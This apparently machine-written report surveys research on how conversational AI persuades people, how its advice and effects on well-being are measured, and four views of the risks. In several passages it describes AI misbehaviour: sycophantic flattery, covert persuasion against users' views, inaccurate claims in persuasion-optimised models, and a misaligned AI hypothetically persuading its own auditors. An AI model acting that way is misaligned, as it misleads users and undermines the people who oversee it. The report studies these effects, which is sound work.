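# Measuring how conversational AI affects people and society: persuasion, advice and well-being

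## What is measured, and with which methods

Conversational AI refers to systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that are built on a large language model and that people talk with in text or speech. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text of its own. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. People use these systems for help with homework and tax forms, but also to discuss political doubts, symptoms and quarrels with a partner, and in some cases for company. Researchers are increasingly trying to measure how these conversations affect users. Much of this research concerns persuasion, which means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. Researchers also study whether the advice is safe to follow and how regular use affects well-being and public life.

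Political scientists, psychologists, doctors and computer scientists all study these questions, each with the methods of their own field. A computer scientist who scores a model's answers and a psychologist who asks people how lonely they feel may both report on chatbot safety while measuring entirely different things.

### Outcomes

A factual belief, such as whether crime rose last year, can be right or wrong, so researchers can record both whether it changed and whether it became more accurate. An attitude is an evaluation with no correct answer, such as support for a wealth tax, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to mark their agreement on a scale. An intention is what people say they will do, and behaviour is what they then do. Well-being covers mood, loneliness, satisfaction with life and symptoms of illness, mostly as people report them in questionnaires. Population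 effects are changes in a society as a whole, such as a different election result or a narrower range of opinions in circulation. They can't be calculated by adding up individual effects, because rival campaigns with equally good chatbots may cancel each other out, and because people who have changed their minds talk to people who never used a chatbot.

A study that measures beliefs, attitudes or intentions may not show what people will do. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental habits, sums up earlier work on persuasion by saying that effects are "neither uniform nor interchangeable across beliefs, intentions, and behavior". The best direct evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. People counted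 as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the chatbot that moved attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But other results also suggest that changing people's minds is separate from getting sympathisers to act. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue moved attitudes most but produced the fewest signatures. Attitudes also moved mainly among people who had not supported the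 petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

Researchers can also observe directly whether people give money. The final experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) counted real donations to Save the Children. But signing a petition or making a small donation takes little effort or money, so the results may not carry over to vaccination or a change of diet.

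### Tests without people

The cheapest method is the model-only test, in which a researcher sends a system a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies. For example, the prompts might be a hundred descriptions of symptoms, scored by whether the system recommends hospital care in the urgent cases. Anyone can repeat such a test or run it on a new model the day it comes out. It is the right method for questions about a system's output.

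Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, argued that developers and regulators rely on static tests for questions those tests cannot answer. First, some behaviour appears only when people and models interact. They cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which the model that scored better alone did not always perform better with a user. Second, the tasks in standard tests differ from what people ask. Third, a reply's score does not establish what the reader will go on to feel, believe or do. A later revision emphasises harms that build up through long use, such as emotional dependence. Because dependence is not a property of any single reply, a tester could read a thousand harmless-looking replies without finding it.

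The same paper acknowledges that a model-only test can overstate a danger as well as miss one, since a model that often produces falsehoods may do little damage if its users notice and reject them. To address this, Ibrahim and colleagues propose "human interaction evaluation" as a complement to model-only tests and a way of checking them. It involves studying people as they use a model, through either the process (what they ask, how often they revise) or the result (how they feel afterwards, whether they take the advice).

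Researchers can also test assistants with a simulated user, a second AI system that plays the human side of a long conversation. This costs little and lets them study situations that would be unethical to arrange with real people, such as a teenager growing attached to a companion app. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulators with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with customer-service tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations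 underestimated assistants on hard tasks, overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, and were worst at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), simulated users commonly talk too much, slip out of role and lose track of their goals.

Both comparisons concern getting a task done. Studies of persuasion and well-being would also need to know whether a simulated user changes its opinion, or grows lonelier, when a person would, which neither comparison tests.

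Long conversations also produce more text than people can read, so researchers use autograders, AI systems that score or classify the transcripts. The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that earlier campaigned on the harms of social media, points out that autograders tend to favour replies from their own family of models. It adds that researchers run most tests through a programming interface, while the public uses an app with its own hidden instructions and design, and that some companion services offer researchers no such interface.

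### Experiments with people

If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may seek out chatbots. A randomised experiment distinguishes between these explanations by assigning people to treatments by chance. With enough participants, the groups then resemble each other in age, temperament, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference between them is due to the treatment.

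The choice of control group determines what an experiment measures. A passive control group only fills in the questionnaires, so comparing against it measures the combined effect of the treatment, its novelty and the attention participants receive. An active control group does something similar to the treatment group but without the ingredient under study. In the petition experiments, its members chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Comparing against an active group excludes the effects that any pleasant chat would have. This matters a good deal in studies of well-being, because twenty minutes of friendly talk about anything may lift someone's mood.

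Most persuasion research consists of survey experiments, in which paid participants hold one assigned conversation inside a questionnaire. Random assignment makes these experiments good at showing that the conversation caused the change. They are weaker at showing that the same change would happen outside a survey because, as Hackenburg and colleagues say of their own petition study, payment secures attention that people may not give in an ordinary encounter. Field experiments also use random assignment but take place in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot for eight weeks, and it covertly argued against some users' views. Field experiments cost more, and the researcher has less control over what happens during them.

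*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes problems that AI adds to randomized trials. Members of the control group can use a chatbot on their own phones. Participants in the same class or office can tell each other what they learned. The company may update the model partway through the trial, so that early and late participants receive different treatments under the same name. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the model version, check what participants actually used, and limit their claims to the kind of user, task and system they studied.

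The guidelines also call for preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated record of what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without this record, a team that measures twenty outcomes can report only the two that came out well. According to the guidelines, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern when other researchers test them on new data. For a new causal claim, the guidelines set a threshold ten times as strict as the customary one in twenty: chance alone should produce the result less than five times in a thousand.

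Follow-up means going back to participants after days, weeks or months. An opinion that changes during a conversation may change back within days. The outcomes of interest for advice come later, so a trial of personal advice has to measure both whether people followed it and whether they were better off.

### A worked example

In an invented experiment, 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should build a tram line" from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). 500 of them are randomly assigned to a chatbot that argues for the tram, and the other 500 to a chat about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the tram group averages 58 and the cooking group 51. The percentage-point shift is the difference between these final averages, 58 − 51 = 7. The tram group rose by 8 points, but one point is subtracted because the cooking group also rose by a point without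 hearing any argument for trams.

Other studies use seven-point scales or loneliness questionnaires, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread. If the SD here is 28 points, the 7-point effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD. On a topic where people agree more closely, with an SD of 14, the same 7 points would be 0.5 SD. An effect can therefore be larger in SDs because people's views were more alike, as well as because the argument was better. With these group sizes, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3.5 to 10.5 points.

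Suppose that only 350 of the 500 people in the tram group held the conversation, and that the rest closed the chat window but still answered the last question. The 7 points are then the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never talked with it, the average effect on those who did was 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points. The 7-point figure is the better estimate of what would happen if a campaign offered the chatbot to everyone.

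Drop-out is worse because the people who leave give no answers. Suppose 100 members of the tram group find the chatbot irritating and quit the study. The 400 who stay average 58, and the 100 who quit would have averaged 44. The true average is then 55.2 and the true shift is 4.2 points, but a researcher who looks only at completed questionnaires will report a shift of 7. Careful researchers compare how many people left each group and who they were.

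A shift of 7 points also does not mean that 7 per cent of people changed sides, since everybody may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten by 70. Percentage points represent a share of people only on a yes-or-no question. Kalla reports effects in both SDs and percentage points. One openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 points on a yes-or-no item, and eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 point. The ratio of points to SDs differs between the two (roughly 58 in the first, 29 in the second), presumably because the SDs come from a broader measure of attitudes than the single item.

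### Logs and case reports

Experiments are poor at finding rare events. If one conversation in several thousand goes badly wrong, a trial with 1,000 participants will probably miss it. Usage-log analysis instead examines real conversations in bulk, and one such study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An autograder usually classifies the conversations so that researchers don't see who said what. Logs record what people ask for and how often, but not what users did afterwards or how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. The companies hold the fullest records and have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them. Outside researchers use public collections such as WildChat and ShareGPT, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that these come from self-selected users who may not be typical.

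Case reports, written by doctors, journalists or lawyers, describe one person closely. They are often the first sign of a new kind of harm, and they can follow events over months in a way no questionnaire does. But they don't show how common the harm is, and they have no comparison group. When very many people use a product, some will fall ill while using it, even if the product does them no harm. A case report can therefore show how a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not whether the person would have developed it anyway.

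### The price of studying people

Designing a study, getting ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results takes weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper from a neighbouring field that tests how far AI helps people with laboratory work. Models change in that time, and even a new screen layout could alter the outcome. Paskov and colleagues, whose interviews with 16 practitioners the 2026 guidelines cite, heard the same complaint, and also heard that users change. A control group that has had another year's practice with chatbots is no longer the same baseline. Keeping the model version fixed during a study solves the first problem, but the result then applies to a version that people may have stopped using. A finding about how people respond to flattery or to a large number of facts should stay relevant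 longer than a ranking of products.

To save money, researchers tend to study people who are easy to recruit. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 early studies of this kind and found that few aimed to study a particular population or explained their choice of sample. Studying harm also poses an ethical problem, because researchers may have to expose people to a chatbot to learn whether it harms them.

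The best-known case of researchers getting this wrong took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A team with ties to the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted AI-written comments without anyone on the forum knowing. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) dates this to between November 2024 and March 2025, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The team measured success by counting "deltas", the marks that posters award to a comment that has changed their view.

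The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 in a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The accounts had posed as, among other things, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For each person the accounts answered, a second model had guessed age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from the person's posting history. The instructions to that model, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

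A university ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the team later switched from arguments about values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had read every comment before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum. This is a fair reply to only part of the defence, because researchers can use an archive to compare a model's arguments with human ones, but not to test whether a new argument changes the minds of people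 on the forum.

The lead investigator received a formal warning. The university first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but after Reddit announced legal demands, it said that the researchers had decided not to publish. It added, in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left its employment in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. The draft's finding that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters therefore never went through journal review. The finding also rests on deltas, which record public concessions on a debating forum and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

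The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers may sometimes skip consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must afterwards tell people what happened and let them withdraw their data, and they also need permission from whoever looks after the community. Hurst thought that the invented trauma therapist would probably have failed the condition on risk, though she allowed that a committee might not have foreseen this. Permission from those who look after the community addresses effects on the community as a whole, which individual consent does not cover. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether a forum for honest argument can still function once its members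 suspect that they are arguing with bots.

The psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene describe an older compromise for misinformation research, in which researchers recruit people openly, tell them the study's general subject, and explain its exact purpose afterwards. Participants may behave a little differently because they know they are being observed.

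## Four views of what conversational AI does to people

Researchers who accept the same experimental results draw different conclusions from them, partly because they have different dangers and benefits in mind. Most of the debate is between four overlapping positions, and several of the people below have published findings that support a position other than their own.

### AI as a new source of power

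In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observe that many public decisions go to whoever persuades best. Parties compete for voters, interest groups for public support and charities for donors, and a small advantage can decide a close election. The team includes Christopher Summerfield and other researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They found that AI changes minds in text conversations more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They conclude that contests now decided by motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most capable AI. A campaign with a better model might then beat one with a stronger case and more talented speakers.

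Hackenburg and colleagues defend drawing such a large conclusion from text conversations alone. They say that campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle and that politicians in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp. Some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

Power could then concentrate among the users of persuasive AI or among its suppliers. Large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments can buy the best systems to replace the professionals they now employ. Equal access would remove that advantage but leave the suppliers' power intact. If both parties in an election rent their chatbots from the same company, that company can decide which positions its models argue for. Scammers and propagandists would benefit too, because a shortage of people to hold conversations has so far limited them.

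The argument also covers misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system could itself try to influence important decisions, including the judgments of the people who audit it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay sceptical of the whole position, describes the fear that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

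A misaligned system would not need a mass audience. Auditors have to read what it writes, so the main objection to the fear about elections, that it is hard to get people's attention, hardly applies. But the experiments provide less support for this concern, because they tested systems that researchers had told to persuade members of the public, mostly about policy. An auditor who suspects the system of deception is much warier.

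Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI persuasion could have good effects as well as bad ones. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, and conversations full of information could leave citizens better informed. They argue that the result depends on what AI replaces, since much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading.

### Persuasion needs an audience

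Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla agree that chatbots are highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation has begun, but they doubt that many such conversations begin. Their argument goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied this to AI. Campaigns spend a great deal just to get voters' attention, whereas survey experiments guarantee attention by paying participants. Anyone who assumes that the whole electorate would respond like the participants will therefore overstate the threat.

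This argument would hold even if AI were very persuasive. Chen and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Kalla, an author of both papers, has thus come to accept the premise about persuasive power but still doubts the conclusion about elections.

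A company could try to create the missing conversations by having its chatbot bring up politics, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that it would face a dilemma. If the chatbot mentions an issue only where it fits naturally, most users will seldom encounter the message, and a passing remark will have little effect on those who do. If the chatbot argues harder or more often, people notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the *New York Times* ran a column about it the same month. Users who notice may switch to a competitor. Outsiders can also catch the company by auditing its chatbot, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the replies. The chatbot can most easily discuss politics with users who raise it themselves, but they are likely to be the most politically engaged,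 and their opinions are the hardest to change.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these obstacles to limit persuasive systems "for good and ill", so they would hinder a health service trying to talk people out of smoking as well as a propagandist.

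Tadepalli says the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. Tadepalli also argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but finds none in the 2026 midterm elections or in known foreign influence operations. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because investigators can assess only the covert operations they have caught.

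Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also say that their reassuring conclusion may not hold in the future. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, and the opportunities for persuasion may grow as people talk to chatbots about more of their lives. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to rise if it became easier to get many people to talk with persuasive models.

### Influence through evidence

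The psychologist Tom Stafford regards the persuasiveness of AI as good news. His *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025) responds to two large experiments in which chatbots changed political opinions. In both, the chatbots persuaded mainly by citing evidence and making arguments. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion did less well, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. Chatbots therefore change minds the way any honest advocate does. According to Stafford, they add scale, because until now a conversation required a person at the other end.

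Stafford's next premise is that persuasion depends on trust, and trust depends on reliability over time. If a model starts producing lies, people will learn to discount it, and it will lose its power to persuade. People also hear from friends, journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns, and events can prove a claim wrong. Stafford concludes that persuasion has to work "with the grain of reality", which over time favours the people whose case best fits the facts. Stafford compares chatbots with books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years.

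Stafford's view in the essay that the models "weren't even that persuasive" is out of date because it came before the contests with expert persuaders. But those contests support the essay's premise about how AI persuades, since Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation.

Other researchers have tried to put this kind of influence to use. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, for example, used dialogues with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The case for AI advice on health, law or money depends on what people would do otherwise. Someone who has to wait weeks for a doctor may be choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and a guess. A chatbot that is right less often than a good doctor could still improve that person's decisions. Even the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against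 the harms of chatbots, accepts that AI can reduce symptoms of depression and support learning. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School reports that advocates of companion chatbots think the technology could relieve loneliness.

The weakest premise in Stafford's argument is that unreliable models will lose people's trust. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and people who don't notice a falsehood have no reason to trust its source less. Stafford considers a pessimistic scenario in which each side finds, misrepresents or invents facts until facts lose their value, and replies that "some corruption isn't complete corruption". He expects correction to come over years and through institutions, so an experiment with a single conversation can neither confirm nor refute it.

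Rand, who worked on both experiments that encouraged Stafford, is more cautious. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand points out that the chatbots' claims are not necessarily accurate and that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views* also reports that the chatbots' arguments tended to become less accurate as they contained more information.

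### Harm that nobody intended

Some researchers and campaigners believe that AI does the most harm in conversations where nobody has told the chatbot to change the user's mind, which is most conversations. Users ask whether a friend behaved badly, what to text a partner, or whether a theory about the universe makes sense. In this view, the harm comes from flattery, dependence and users' habit of letting the chatbot make judgments for them.

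*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account. Its authors, who work at Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead this person to believe wrongly that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure the person, without their noticing, to put economic needs ahead of the environment. Or it might draft a public comment that the person doesn't agree with but submits for lack of time.

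The definition of disempowerment excludes some familiar complaints about technology. People who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but they can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. Taking advice doesn't count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the person's values.

Ordinary chatbots might cause this harm because developers train them on people's ratings of replies, and most ratings record what people like at that moment. People may like agreement and flattery, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to conversations with a potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Training on approval could therefore strengthen the behaviour without anyone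 at the company wanting it. Sharma and colleagues also mention a more innocent explanation, that people have a robust desire to defer to others.

Repeated lapses can add up. Someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's judgment makes later decisions without that friend. On a larger scale, Sharma and colleagues connect their work to "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' scenario in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it. If their work also expresses values that are not quite their own, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone. This last step is a conjecture that researchers cannot test with records of individual conversations.

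The Center for Humane Technology argues that a generation had already grown up with social media by the time the evidence of harm was strong enough to act on. People have taken up chatbots faster. This is a good reason to start measuring early, but the history of social media can't show whether chatbots do comparable damage.

Zak Stein, interviewed in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, proposes that people become dependent on chatbots through attachment, the psychological system that bonds infants to their caregivers and shapes later relationships. According to Stein, people develop resilience and learn to regulate their emotions through relationships with others, who sometimes disagree with them or tire of them. A companion chatbot never pushes back, so someone who comes to prefer it loses that practice. Stein thinks the cases of delusion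 and suicide in the news are a smaller problem overall than the many people who will confide in machines instead of friends and never be diagnosed. He compares giving up such a companion to leaving a bad relationship, and rejects the comparison with drug addiction.

Stein's theory goes further than the evidence supports. He also hypothesises that long chats disturb the brain's "mirror neurons" and can bring on states like psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review is less of a problem for Sharma and colleagues than for Stein, because a chatbot can mislead a user who feels no attachment to it.

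Stein also founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition, together with the Center for Humane Technology, a research centre at the University of North Carolina and two other groups. Its first conference was held at the university on 19 and 20 October 2026. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), they agreed on seven research areas, including mental illness, dependence, learning, relationships and child development. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, said, "We are in a public health emergency."

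The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) presents the agenda as a response to psychological harms, and the coalition calls its own literature review a joint effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Researchers who follow the agenda may look harder for harm than for benefit. But campaigners are not the only people concerned. SmarterArticles describes a workshop for the World Health Organization in January 2026 at which experts recommended treating generative AI use as a public mental health concern, even when the product has nothing to do with mental health.

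### Where the views are compatible

People who fear AI's new power to persuade are mostly making a claim about how much a conversation shifts those who have it, while people who doubt its reach are mostly making a claim about how many will have one. The average effect across everyone is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average shift among them, as with an intention-to-treat effect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the shift, and acknowledge that exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied what happens when exposure depends on people's choices. Reach also affects the shift, because a company that wants to reach many people without their noticing has to make the message weaker. Multiplying the largest possible reach by the largest shift in an experiment would therefore overestimate the effect.

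Someone can also doubt that chatbots have much effect on people's politics and still worry about their everyday use. People who ask a chatbot about their marriage have already chosen to listen, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience. Perhaps few people discuss elections with a chatbot while many ask it about their private lives.

Users' reactions may protect them from a chatbot that quietly argues against their opinions, but not from one that tells them what they want to hear. In the field experiment, people became less willing to recommend the chatbot that argued against them. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations that could leave users worse off. Both results can be true if people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that opposes them. Commercial pressure would then discourage companies from trying to change customers' minds but reward them for agreeing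 with customers.

This is harder to reconcile with Stafford's optimism, which depends on people ceasing to trust an unreliable source. They may not do so if its errors are pleasant. Even so, chatbots could improve most people's knowledge and still seriously harm a few, so judgments of them will differ depending on whether one looks at the average or the worst cases.

### The questions in dispute

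The holders of these views part on ten questions.

1. **How far does one conversation move opinions, and why?** They agree that it can move them. Stafford takes the power of facts as a sign of human reason at work. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open the possibility that people treat a large number of arguments as a rough sign of a strong case. They also found that most of the effect had faded months later.

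2. **Does persuasion carry over from paid experiments to ordinary use?** Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think that most of it does not. But they tested a restrained instruction on a single issue, and a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

3. **Does AI persuade better towards truth than towards falsehood?** Stafford's argument needs truth to have an advantage, at least in the long run. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well, the outcome depends on the people who build and instruct the models.

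4. **Where does legitimate influence end and manipulation begin?** Simon says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving them. It is less clear how to classify a chatbot that gives true reasons but conceals that its owner chose the side, or one that flatters users although nobody intended it to.

5. **What happens to elections, public knowledge and the spread of opinion?** Hackenburg and colleagues think that influence could flow to whoever owns or controls the best systems, while Tadepalli sees no trace of this so far. The same few models might also make people's opinions more alike.

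6. **Can anyone judge the safety of advice from the answers alone?** A good answer helps only if the user supplies the right facts and understands the reply.

7. **Do people follow AI advice, and are they better off for it?** Optimists compare the chatbot with the poor advice, or none, that many people would otherwise get. Their critics worry about people who would have done better to consult someone else or to think for themselves.

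8. **Are the answers people like good for them?** If they are, a company can improve its chatbot by training it on users' approval. If they aren't, the same training can make it worse while its ratings rise.

9. **Does regular chatbot use harm well-being and social life?** Stein expects chatbots to displace human relationships, and advocates of companion chatbots expect them to relieve loneliness. Both could be right about different users.

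10. **How often do conversations go badly wrong?** Sharma and colleagues find that severe cases make up a very small share of conversations but, given how many people use chatbots, a meaningful number in absolute terms. People who accept the same rate can still disagree about whether it is tolerable.

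## How far one conversation moves opinions, and why

In recent British experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with an AI model that argued for a policy raised people's agreement with that policy by roughly 8 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is smaller on opinions of famous politicians, and it depends on the model and its instructions. Few researchers in the field now doubt that the effect exists, but they disagree about what causes it. Knowing the cause would help predict how persuasive the next generation of models will be and make current models less persuasive.

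### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, and chatbots running on 19 models argued for stances on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. In February 2026, *Science* corrected the paper's description of its sample.

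One of the four things the researchers varied was scale, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it disappeared among companies' own products, which differ in their later training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in scale would add.

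That gap points to post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds. They first trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no measurable difference. They also used some 56,000 conversations to train a "reward model" to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. According to a preprint of the same study, it raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a company that stops its own chatbot from campaigning does not prevent others from using a model that can. The commercial models gained much less,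 about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Instructions mattered about as much as this training. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some techniques well regarded by psychologists did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

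The fourth factor was personalisation. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on age, gender, party and similar details. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the team used part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate. These combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

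### Information density and its cost in accuracy

Whatever made the chatbots more persuasive usually also made them make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75 per cent among the companies' own models.

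However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.77, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the data are consistent with either a weak or an almost perfect relationship.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample, rated 81 per cent of the claims in the whole study as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate,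 compared with 16 per cent on average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a large Llama model to make up information, it told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. This suggests that the errors do not themselves make models more persuasive. They are probably a by-product of having to keep supplying specific facts, since a model will at some point run out of accurate ones, although the experiments did not test this directly.

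Not every kind of persuasion training reduces accuracy. Training on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive. Selecting replies for their predicted persuasiveness made the models more persuasive but 2.2 points less accurate. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from rewarding persuasion without also checking whether the claims are true. Developers could add such a check, but the study does not show how persuasive the models would then be.

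### Candidates and ballot questions

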